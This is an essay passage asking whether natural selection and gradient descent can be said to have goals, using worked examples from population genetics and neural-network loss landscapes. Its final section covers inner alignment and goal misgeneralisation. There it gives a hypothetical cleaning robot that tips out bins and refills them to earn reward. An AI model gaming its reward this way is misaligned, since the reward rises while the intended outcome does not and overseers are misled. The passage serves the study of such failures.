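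The chapter's other reason is that a population's mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only under particular conditions. Birch lists four that must all hold in the standard model: one gene affects fitness, mating is random, individuals differ only in survival, and the fitness of each type doesn't depend on how common the types are.

### Cooperators and defectors

Suppose that a population contains cooperators and defectors, and that offspring always behave like their parents. Each individual meets one other at random. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves 5. If p is the fraction of cooperators, then

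- a cooperator leaves 3p offspring on average
- a defector leaves 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p
- the mean for the whole population is 1 + 3p − p²

A defector leaves 1 + p more offspring than a cooperator, whatever p is, so defectors spread. Here is what happens if the population starts with 90% cooperators:

| Generation | Cooperators | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
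| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

A population of cooperators has a mean fitness of 3, the highest possible with these payoffs. Once a few defectors appear, selection reduces mean fitness to 1, the lowest possible. If all the payoffs were halved, the proportions of cooperators and defectors would change in exactly the same way, but the defectors would end up leaving half an offspring each on average, and the population would die out.

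Now suppose that a cooperator and a defector who meet share the 5 offspring equally, leaving 2.5 each. Mean fitness is still 1 + 3p − p², so the landscape is identical. But a cooperator now leaves 1.5 − p more offspring than a defector, which is always positive, so cooperators take over and mean fitness rises to 3. Two populations on the same landscape therefore move in opposite directions. The direction depends on which type leaves more offspring than its current rivals, and mean fitness doesn't show this.

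With the original payoffs, the population still counts as an optimising system by Flint's definition. It reaches the all-defector state from any mixture that includes defectors, and any cooperators added later die out. So selection has an end state here, but mean fitness in that state is not high.

Someone who says that selection "wants" fitness may instead mean that each individual ends up with the behaviour that leaves it the most offspring, given what the others do. This is true of the defectors, since a lone cooperator among them would leave no offspring. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. Birch separates this claim about individuals from the claim about the population's mean fitness, and also separates claims about where evolution stops from claims about its direction.

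Even the claim about individuals can fail. In some populations, each of three types outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, so each spreads in turn and none takes over permanently. If the population returns to exactly the same mixture of types, any quantity that depends only on that mixture also returns to its earlier value, so it cannot have risen throughout the cycle.

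### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate of increase in mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls, and Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. But he can hardly have meant that mean fitness never falls, because he also constructed an example in which it does.

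George Price offered an explanation in 1972. On his reading, which is now standard, the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that would occur if each version of a gene kept the average effect on fitness that it had at the start. For separate generations, the theorem becomes

partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance / mean fitness

In generation 0, cooperators have a fitness of 2.7 and defectors 4.6, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9², or about 0.325. Dividing by the mean of 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.112. If the two fitnesses had stayed the same, the new mixture of 84% cooperators and 16% defectors would have had a mean of about 3.00. But everyone now meets more defectors, so the fitnesses fall to 2.52 and 4.36, and the mean drops to 2.82. The theorem gives the +0.112 exactly but omits the further change of −0.187 caused by the fall in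 both fitnesses.

Some biologists treat the partial change as the part due to natural selection. They could then say that selection always pushes fitness up, while something else pushes it down. Birch objects that selection often also causes the rest of the change. It does in the example, where defectors became more common only because of selection.

Okasha suggested calling the partial change the effect of selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the population's other genes. Birch replies that selection can't act without changing this environment when the effects of genes depend on how common they are. In those cases, the claim is true only because selection in a constant environment never happens.

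### Good genes in bad combinations

In 1964 P. A. P. Moran showed that mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next even if no individual's fitness depends on what others do. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, summarises Moran's results for two genes, which also show that gene frequencies don't determine mean fitness and that a population can come to rest somewhere other than a peak in mean fitness.

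A simplified example shows how mean fitness can fall. Imagine an insect with one gene for dark or pale wings and another that makes it rest on dark or pale bark. Each insect has one copy of each gene and inherits each from either parent at random. Insects that match their bark all survive, but birds eat half of the others. At first, half the population is dark and rests on dark bark, and the other half is pale and rests on pale bark. All of them survive, so mean fitness is 1.

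If the insects mate at random, half of the matings are between the two kinds, and half of the offspring from those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is mismatched, so mean fitness is 0.875. Birds remove half of the mismatched insects, but mating produces more, and mean fitness falls to about 0.84 in the generation after that. Throughout, half of the insects carry the gene for dark wings and half carry the gene for resting on dark bark, so the population stays at the same point on a map of gene frequencies.

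As Birch explains, a gene spreads if its current bearers do better than average, even if it will do harm in the combinations their offspring inherit.

### The organism or the process

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two ways of using the language of agents in biology. Wilson's review of the book gives the example of a cactus whose spines keep off hungry animals. In type 1 thinking, a biologist can treat the cactus as an agent that wants to survive and uses its spines to do so. Type 2 treats selection as the agent, which chose spines for the cactus. Okasha thinks that type 1 is often justified but that type 2 tends to mislead, largely because selection has no general tendency to maximise fitness.

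The distinction fits an older one that the biologist Colin Pittendrigh drew in 1958, when he introduced the word "teleonomy" to separate the goal-directedness of living things from the discredited idea that evolution follows a plan. Okasha accepts the separation, but he isn't sure that teleonomy is a single phenomenon. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. He suspects that people group such processes together only because they all look like deliberate effort, unless the processes all involve an inner representation of the end state.

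Okasha defends type 1 thinking as a useful fiction. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and biologists say that the workers want the queen's offspring reared instead, though bees are too simple to want this. A biologist could say only that egg-eating has a function, but that would describe a single trait. Attributing a goal to the whole bee assumes that its various traits evolved because they all contribute to its fitness, which Okasha calls unity of purpose.

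The assumption that everything an organism does serves its own reproduction is sometimes false. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. This harms the fly by leaving it with far fewer working sperm, but it benefits the chromosome because the surviving sperm carry it. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but not the ant. Okasha argues that such conflicts are usually minor, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them.

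Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, and that people with conflicting aims are still agents. In some plants, genes in the mitochondria (structures that supply a cell with energy) stop the plant from producing pollen. Okasha says we can't regard this as the plant's goal, but Wilson suggests we could say the plant "tolerates" it. We could say this only after learning that the plant doesn't produce pollen, so the description doesn't help us predict anything.

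Selection's lack of a unified purpose is another reason not to treat it as an agent. Selection spread both the traits that help the fly mate and the genes that destroy its sperm. All they have in common is that they were copied more often than the alternatives, which describes how selection works without adding a goal.

### Mother Nature's reasons

Dennett sees no harm in extending the intentional stance to evolution. *Nature's Mind* (2005) illustrates his view with ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants only react to a chemical and have no concept of death or hygiene. Dennett's answer to the question of who recognised the reason for such behaviour is "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." He calls such reasons "free-floating rationales", because they explain why a trait evolved although nobody had them in mind.

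Dennett defends describing evolution in terms of goals and strategies in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of a book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Godfrey-Smith warns of "Darwinian paranoia", the habit of seeing plots and strategies behind every outcome of evolution. He prefers to ask what would happen to a given mutation in a given population. Dennett compares this to theorising with both hands tied behind one's back. He notes that biologists of every kind talk about strategies, and that Godfrey-Smith himself writes of cells whose activities are "suppressed". Above all, he asks for examples of biologists misled by this language, and says he found none in the book.

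Biologists once commonly explained traits by the good of the group or the species. Anyone who reasoned that way about a population of cooperators and defectors would wrongly expect cooperation to last. Dennett can fairly reply that these biologists chose the wrong beneficiary. He thinks biologists should always ask who benefits when they explain a trait, and that question gives the right answer here, because each defector gains by defecting. But the prediction comes from treating the defector as the agent, and treating natural selection as an agent called Mother Nature adds nothing to it.

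von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances*, makes a related objection. He agrees with Dennett that someone who looked only at the physics would miss real patterns in natural selection. But the intentional stance requires beliefs as well as desires, and Mother Nature's supposed beliefs do no work, since she simply does what she "desires". A chess player can overlook a threat, but selection never overlooks anything in this sense, because it has no view of the situation that could be mistaken.

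### Grafen's proofs

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to put the idea of organisms as maximising agents on a mathematical footing. He starts with an equation of Price's. Give each individual a score that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the fraction of its copies of a gene that are of a certain version. If there is no mutation and inheritance is fair, then

change in average score = covariance of fitness and score / mean fitness

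The covariance is positive if individuals with high scores tend to leave more offspring. Offspring with a single parent copy its score, so the equation also covers the cooperators and defectors. If cooperators score 1 and defectors 0, the covariance in generation 0 is −0.171. Dividing by 2.89 gives −0.059, which is the fall from 90% cooperators to 84%.

Grafen then borrows from economics the idea of an agent choosing, from a set of options, the one that maximises some quantity. He proved several links between this kind of choice and natural selection. One is that every individual has the best available trait exactly when there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. His first proofs assumed that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. He later extended them to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness,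 which also counts an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related.

Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show what selection leads to. The state they describe is not the same as an equilibrium, as sickle-cell anaemia shows. At q = 1/6 the population is at equilibrium, yet its members differ greatly in fitness. If everyone were AS, everyone would have the best available trait, and selection would have no differences to act on. But a quarter of their children would be AA and a quarter SS, and mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.7. Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases. Birch adds that the proofs don't show that populations get closer to the best trait over time, since they are just as compatible with cycling.

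Another biologist, Andy Gardner, appeals instead to Fisher's theorem, which he says identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximising fitness as her agenda. According to *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021), Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. The calculation for the defectors supports Okasha, because the theorem gives a positive number there without any reference to what individuals are trying to do.

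### What the goal predicts

Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, offers a more modest reason to expect well-adapted organisms. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The temporary stops depend on genetic details, but mutations can eventually move the population past them. At the final stop, each individual does as well as it can given what the others do. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected people from malaria without causing anaemia would spread. Birch points out that theory alone can't show that a population will reach the final stop, because the right mutations have to occur and the environment has to stay the same for long enough.

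The assumption that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness should be most accurate for traits that have evolved for a long time in stable conditions, with little conflict among an organism's genes. Birch suggests that biologists can also work backwards from a trait that is close to the best possible, by asking which special conditions held in its past and testing the answer.

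Describing selection itself as aiming at fitness predicts much less. It predicts the right direction of change for the sickle-cell gene, but the wrong one for the cooperators and defectors. Even when the direction is right, it can suggest a better outcome than selection can produce. In the sickle-cell example, one child in 36 is still born with anaemia when mean fitness is as high as selection can make it.

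## What does gradient descent aim at when there are many minima?

Unlike natural selection, gradient descent has a written objective, so anyone who can find the function's lowest point can check whether a run reached it. Many runs don't, because a function can have many minima and the procedure has no way to compare them.

### Two unequal valleys

Flint's square-root function has two minima of equal depth. Adding x to it tilts the curve and makes the left valley deeper than the right one:

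f(x) = (x² − 2)² + x

| Place | x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the left valley | −1.47 | −1.44 |
| Top of the ridge between them | 0.13 | 4.06 |
| Bottom of the right valley | 1.35 | 1.38 |

With small steps, gradient descent goes to whichever valley is on the same side of the ridge as its starting point. From a starting guess of 1, it stops near 1.35, where the value is 2.8 above the lowest value.

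Whether this run succeeded depends on what its goal was. It failed if the goal was the lowest point, but succeeded if any local minimum would do. If the goal was a value below some threshold, the run succeeds with a threshold of 2 and fails with a threshold of 1. A threshold is also a poor description of the program's behaviour. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from 1 lowers the value from 2 to about 1.40. A program whose goal was any value below 1.5 could stop there, but this one continues until the slope is nearly zero. An engineer who is satisfied with 1.5 may stop the run early, but then the threshold is the engineer's goal.

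MEG, the score for how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour, gives very different results for different candidates. Suppose the starts are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and count the valley that x reaches as the program's single decision. About 53% of the starts lie to the left of the ridge, so the program reaches the lowest point 53% of the time. The best prediction that "reach the lowest point" can offer is therefore "left, with probability 0.53", and its score is

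0.53 ln 0.53 + 0.47 ln 0.47 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.002 nats

The goal "reach the bottom of the valley it starts in" predicts every run with certainty and scores 0 − ln 0.5 = 0.69, the maximum. This goal refers to the starting point, which is an input to the program. MacDermott and colleagues allow goals to refer to inputs because some agents receive their goal as an instruction, and scoring them fairly requires counting that instruction as part of the goal.

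The high score is weaker evidence for the goal than it looks. A program that always crossed the ridge into the other valley would also get 0.69 for the same goal, because MEG scores reliably missing a target as highly as reliably hitting it. More importantly, the goal leads to a wrong prediction if someone interferes. If x starts at 1 and someone moves it to −0.5 in the middle of the run, a system whose goal was the valley it started in would climb back over the ridge, but the program slides down to −1.47.

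Changing the program's goal to "reach the bottom of the valley it is in now" fits its behaviour, but I think this restates the mechanism. The supposed goal changes every time somebody pushes x across the ridge, and an observer learns nothing from it beyond the fact that the program goes downhill in small steps.

### Millions of copies of each solution

A neural network has far more than two minima, and many of them are copies of each other. In a layer of ten hidden units, which are neurons between the input and the output, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes. Ten different units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so each minimum has that many copies, all with the same loss.

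Averaging the weights of two networks that solve a task perfectly can produce a network that fails at it. For example, a tiny network can compute the absolute value of a number with two hidden units. One unit multiplies the input by 1 and the other by −1, each replaces a negative result with 0, and the network outputs their sum. For an input of −3, the units produce 0 and 3, so the output is 3. Swapping the units changes the input weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, but the outputs stay the same. Both settings are perfect solutions, but halfway between them both input weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

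Some changes to a network's weights that don't affect its answers are continuous. For instance, one can multiply the weight into such a unit by any positive number and divide the weight out of it by the same number, so each solution lies on a curve of equally good ones. The transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has many more of these symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several, including reordering the parts that relate words to each other and rotating the internal coordinates that all the layers share.

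It would be odd to say that training aims at one of these copies rather than another, since they differ only in how their parts are numbered or scaled.

### Flat places that aren't minima

Gradient descent can also slow down or stop at saddle points. The smallest example is a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the correct answer for an input of 1 is 1, half the squared error is

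L(a, b) = (1 − ab)² / 2

At *a* = *b* = 0 the slope is zero and the loss is 0.5. Moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.01, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it by about 0.01. With small steps, only a run that starts with *b* exactly equal to −*a* ends at this saddle, though other runs may take a while to leave it.

Saddles tend to be flatter in deeper networks. With three weights in a row, moving them all from zero to 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.001. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews theorems about networks like these, which only multiply and add. Under weak assumptions about the data, all their local minima are global. In networks with one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction that curves downwards, but deeper networks also have flatter saddles, for example where all the weights are zero.

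According to a popular argument, saddles should vastly outnumber minima in large networks, because a minimum has to curve upwards in every direction. If each direction at a flat place were equally likely to curve up or down, only one flat place in 1,024 would be a minimum in a network with ten weights, and practically none would be in a network with a billion. The argument is rough, because the directions aren't independent and the symmetries above leave some of them perfectly flat. The review still reports that saddles are common relative to local minima in these high-dimensional losses.

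Several theorems go further and rule out bad local minima altogether. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) warns that practical networks often don't meet the theorems' assumptions, so researchers have to check by experiment. It tested small networks that solve equations from physics. Even with only five units in each of two hidden layers, no run got stuck in a bad minimum, although plain gradient descent stopped at a slightly higher loss than Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

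The absence of bad minima doesn't guarantee success either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a class of networks in which every local minimum that keeps the weights as small as possible is also a global one. Some functions are still hard for these networks to learn because very flat saddles can slow training.

A run can also look finished when it isn't. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that when some image classes were rare in the training data, training often ended at a saddle point of the loss computed on those classes alone. This was not visible in the curvature of the overall loss, which is the loss the engineer wrote down. Somebody who cared mainly about the rare classes would say that the run had stopped well short of its goal.

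### Paths between separately trained networks

Experiments since 2018 have cast doubt on the idea that networks have many separate valleys, as f(x) has two. If they did, the starting point would largely decide where a run ended. In 2018, separate projects by Timur Garipov, Felix Draxler and their co-authors found that paths of low loss join networks trained from different random starts. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits both projects with observing this first. The paths were curved, so the valleys may be parts of one winding valley.

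Jonathan Frankle and colleagues then tested straight lines between the weights of trained networks. They copied a network partway through training and trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders. Afterwards they measured the barrier between the copies, which is roughly how far the loss along the line rises above the loss at its ends. They found a barrier only when the two copies separated early in training.

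Networks with different random starts usually have a high barrier between them. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the order of the hidden units causes this barrier, and that renumbering one network's units to match the other's would remove it. The conjecture is exactly right for the network that removes minus signs. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues supported it with a matching method called Git Re-Basin, but according to *BUMP* (2026), the method worked only for networks that had a particular kind of normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Others later extended the method to more kinds of network.

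Renumbering isn't enough for transformers. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also used rotations and other symmetries, and found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained transformers, including versions of the language model GPT-2. Li and Shen went on to larger models. They let both networks change, where earlier methods had changed one to match the other. Here are the barriers they measured between pairs of Pythia language models:

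| Number of weights | Networks as trained | Method of Theus and colleagues | Method of Li and Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

With a barrier of 0.23, the model at the worst point on the line typically gives the correct next token a probability about 21% lower than the models at the ends do. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. Li and Shen suspect that the barrier depends on training data, random starts and details of the optimiser as well as size.

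The method searches for the changes that lower the barrier most, but every permitted change leaves a network's answers exactly as they were, so it can only choose which copies to compare. This makes the search more restricted than inventing a measure of distance after seeing a system's path, which allows enough freedom to fit any path. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence. It found that if two networks are wide enough, their average performs as well as the originals without any renumbering.

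This doesn't show that gradient descent would ever follow these paths, but it does weaken the comparison with f(x). If a large network's good solutions belong to one connected region, the goal "reach the bottom of the valley it starts in" rules out very few of them. We could then predict almost nothing about the final weights from that goal, even though it scored highest for two valleys.

### Runs that stop on the way down

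So far I have assumed that a run ends at a minimum, but training of large models often stops before reaching one. Engineers usually decide the number of steps in advance, based on the computing power available, and shrink the step size towards the end of the run. They may also end the run because performance on new data has stopped improving. In either case, the loss on the training data could often fall further.

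Some loss functions have no minimum. A common loss for two-class classification is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where *m* is the margin by which the correct class wins. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, a margin of 4 gives 0.018, and a margin of 8 gives 0.0003. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling its final-layer weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow without limit, but never reaches it.

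Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found something similar in small networks that predict a number. Suppose two hidden units compute nearly the same thing, and the network multiplies the tiny difference between them by a huge amount:

100 × [s(x + 0.005) − s(x − 0.005)]

Here *s* is the fixed function that each unit applies. The result is almost exactly the slope of *s*, which neither unit could compute alone. Multiplying by 1,000 and using inputs ten times closer together gives a better approximation, and this can continue without limit. If this slope helps to fit the data, the loss keeps falling as the output weights grow, but more and more slowly. Training often entered such channels from ordinary random starts and reached losses about as good as those at real minima. Without careful inspection, the channels look like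 flat minima.

In *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) had already questioned the usual description of training as getting stuck. He tracked the weights during training and found that they were still moving a long way through flat regions when the loss seemed to have settled.

Someone who thinks gradient descent aims at any local minimum can say that an interrupted run was still heading for one, just as a traveller whose car breaks down may have been heading for London. This is reasonable for a run that stopped early in an ordinary valley. But a channel to infinity has no minimum for the run to head for, because the loss keeps falling along it.

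### A loss that nobody wrote down

If many settings of the weights have equally low loss, something still has to determine which of them a run reaches. The starting point is part of the answer, and the step size is another part. The network with two weights has zero loss wherever ab = 1, which is a curve. These are the end points of three runs that all start from a = 2, b = 0:

| Step size | Final *a* | Final *b* | a² + b² |
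|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.47 |
| 0.4 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 2.61 |

The last column gives the curvature across the valley at the end point. Runs with bigger steps ended at flatter points, although the loss is zero at all three and has no term for flatness.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, explained this by comparing gradient descent with a smooth path that follows the slope continuously. Write *h* for the step size, L′ for the slope and L″ for the curvature, and take a single weight for simplicity. In a time *h*, the smooth path moves the weight by about

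−hL′ + (h²/2)L′L″

The second term appears because the slope changes along the way. Gradient descent ignores the change and moves by −hL′. To find a smooth path that matches it, one has to change the loss so that the second term cancels. The loss that does this is

L + (h/4)(L′)²

because the slope of (L′)² is 2L′L″. With many weights, (L′)² becomes the squared length of the gradient.

The function (x − 3)² shows how well this works. From x = 8 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 7. A smooth path on the original function gets to 7.09 in the same time, and a smooth path on the modified function gets to 7.01. For the network with two weights, the modified loss is

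L × [1 + (h/2)(a² + b²)]

so it penalises large values of a² + b² on the way to the curve, and penalises them more when the steps are bigger.

I think it claims too much to say that training has a hidden goal of lowering the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin point out that the modified loss has the same global minima as the original, and that every local minimum of the original is still a local minimum. On f(x), a run from 1 would still end at 1.35. The extra term changes the outcome only when there are several minima that the altered path could reach, as on the curve ab = 1.

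The extra term also depends on what each step is compared with. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), which sets out to measure the term in a trained network, notes that there is no extra term if one compares each full-data step with the slope of the stated loss, because the step follows that slope exactly by definition. So the same run is both a series of finite steps on the stated loss and, approximately, a smooth path on another one, much as the cooling metal bar descends two functions at once. The second description is still useful because it predicts that bigger steps will tend to lead to flatter solutions.

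Random batches add a further effect. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), each step approximately follows the loss on its own batch plus a penalty of h/4 times the squared slope on that batch. Suppose two batches have the losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². At x = 0 their slopes are −2 and 2, which cancel, so the average loss is at its minimum. But the average of the squared slopes is 4. The penalty therefore depends partly on how much the batches disagree, and where that disagreement varies along a valley floor, the penalty favours the parts where the batches agree. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) applies the same kind of analysis to random batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends it to Adam.

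Noise can also carry a run over a ridge. In f(x), leaving the right valley requires a rise of 2.7, and leaving the left one requires 5.5. Noise of the same strength everywhere will therefore move x from the worse valley to the better one more often than the reverse. If the noise were strong enough for 90% of runs to end in the left valley, the MEG score for "reach the lowest point" would rise from 0.002 to 0.37, so how well that goal describes gradient descent depends on how noisy the procedure is.

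### Steps too big for the valley

A valley can also be too narrow for the step size, h. If the curvature near the bottom is greater than 2/h, each step overshoots by more than the last one did. In f(x), the curvature is 18.0 at the bottom of the left valley, which is the better one, and 13.8 at the bottom of the right. With a step size of 0.12 the limit is 16.7, so the program can settle in the right valley but not in the left. From a start of −1, it ends up alternating forever between about −1.64 and −1.22, where f(x) is −1.16 and −0.95, so "any local minimum" is also wrong as a description of what gradient descent aims at.

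Large networks spend much of their training in a similar condition, which researchers call the edge of stability. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) explains that gradient descent can't settle where the loss curves too sharply for its step size, yet the loss still falls in the long run.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, followed gradient descent step by step in a transformer that classifies small photographs. They used all the training data at every step and a step size of 0.01, so the stability limit on the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, was 200. The sharpness rose during training and reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing from side to side, further each time, and the loss went up. The sharpness then dropped below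 200 and the swings died down, although ordinary theory predicts that they will grow without limit. This cycle repeated for the rest of the run, with the sharpness staying near 200.

The two-weight network with a step size of 0.5, where the limit is 4, gives a rough idea of why. From (2, 0) the first step jumps across the valley to (2, 1), and the second jumps back to (1.5, 0). The loss is 0.5 at all three points, but a² + b² has fallen from 4 to 2.25, and the run soon settles in this flatter part of the valley. In general, swinging across a valley pushes the weights towards places where it is less sharp.

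Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the remaining smooth path, which they call the central flow. It descends the stated loss but never enters the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/h. The loss along this path never rises, even while the loss in actual training jumps up and down. Their derivation was informal, but in tests the equation closely tracked real training on several kinds of network. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, by contrast, fails at the edge of stability. The central flow becomes less accurate with very large steps, and it doesn't cover training on random batches.

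Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend the central flow to Adam and other optimisers. They start from a function of two successive positions, w and w′, that other researchers had proposed:

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|² / 2h

This function is flat exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two, as it does between −1.64 and −1.22 for f(x). Training doesn't simply lower this function, as it would if the function were its objective. In one of Regis and Chewi's models of the process, the midpoint of the two positions changes in the direction that lowers the function, while the distance between them changes in the direction that raises it.

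The central flow suggests a better candidate, lowering the loss without letting the sharpness exceed 2/h. This predicts more than "lower the loss" does, but the engineer chose only the step size, probably for speed, and may never have heard of sharpness. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks persistence is enough for a goal. Rising sharpness triggers swings that lower it again, which Cohen and colleagues describe as negative feedback. By the thermostat standard, keeping the sharpness near 200 is about as much a goal of that run as lowering the loss, but hardly anyone would accept it as one.

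### A target set with many members

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint discusses a computer that uses gradient descent to find a square root. He assumes a function with a single valley, so the target is the lowest point. Elsewhere he allows a target set to have many members. For example, cutting branches off a young tree changes its final shape, but it still grows into one of the many possible full-grown trees. Training a network looks much more like the tree example than the square root one.

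Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it and slightly altered the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions separated by a barrier of higher loss, though both performed about equally well. The same change later in training had much less effect. Using wider networks and gradually increasing the step size at the start made training more stable, but didn't remove the early sensitivity.

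The disturbed run regained its low loss but not its old weights. So if training has a goal in Flint's sense, the goal is low loss rather than any particular weights. This resolves much of the difficulty with many minima. The target set includes the millions of copies, as well as the curves of equal loss, the far ends of the channels and the points between which a run hops, provided the loss there is low. The engineer also wrote down the loss beforehand, so nobody has to invent the target after seeing the result, as they do with the billiard balls that always end up "at rest".

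But the engineer didn't specify how low the value had to be. For f(x), a threshold of 2 puts both valleys in the target set, and every start between −2 and 2 leads to it except the top of the ridge. A threshold of 1 leaves only the left valley. A run from 1 then ends outside the target set, but it doesn't count as a failure by Flint's definition, because it started outside the basin of attraction. People who attribute goals usually want to allow for failure. On this account, though, a program without noise can fail only if somebody interferes with it, because one can always draw the basin to include only the starts that succeed.

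The definition also requires the target set to be small, which is hard to judge. In a large network the set has infinitely many members and may be unbounded, so its size depends on how one measures regions of weights. One could instead ask how often random weights would perform as well as trained ones. For a large language model they practically never would, which is enough to distinguish training from the bottle cap. The exact frequency depends on how one draws the random weights, but no sensible method would change that conclusion.

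Describing gradient descent as aiming at low loss doesn't explain why it reaches one low-loss solution rather than another. The step size, the batches and the choice of optimiser make some solutions more likely than others, in ways regular enough for researchers to predict. An engineer who knows only that the loss will be low can't tell which network a run will produce, and two networks with the same training loss may respond differently to new data.

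## Does a trained network take on the goal it was trained for?

Even if gradient descent has the goal of low loss, the network it produces may have a different goal or none. The training procedure uses the loss to adjust the weights, but the trained network doesn't use it to produce answers. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore behave differently on new data.

### Two objectives

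Hubinger and colleagues call the training objective the "base objective". If a network runs a search of its own, they call that search's objective the "mesa-objective". Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whichever objective training happened to produce that gave good results on the training data.

Suppose that engineers want a robot to keep a park clean, and reward it for every piece of litter it puts in a bin. The robot might learn to tip the bins out and refill them, which earns reward but leaves the park no cleaner. The base objective, which is what training rewards, differs from what the engineers intended, and Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing that gap outer alignment. Suppose instead that an agent is rewarded for reaching the doors in mazes, but learns to reach red things because every door in training was red. The reward matches what the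 engineers intended, but the agent has learned an objective that only happened to agree with it in training. Inner alignment is the task of closing this second gap, between the base objective and the one the agent learned.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the inner gap, between a network's own goal and the one it was trained for, to human evolution. They say that evolution, to a first approximation, selected people for passing on their genes, but few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. They call this only an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. Natural selection has no general tendency to maximise fitness, so the comparison is better used to show that a process without goals can produce creatures that have them.

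The term "mesa-objective" applies only to networks that search. A network that doesn't search can still do well in training for a reason that leads to unwanted behaviour afterwards. Researchers usually call this goal misgeneralisation.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A clear early demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

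McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs they had built to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies only on shared words will predict that it does. On pairs like this, the worst copy got none right and the best got 66%. So whether a network learned to use word order depended on chance, because the loss didn't settle it. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that such a flexible network is equally likely to settle in.

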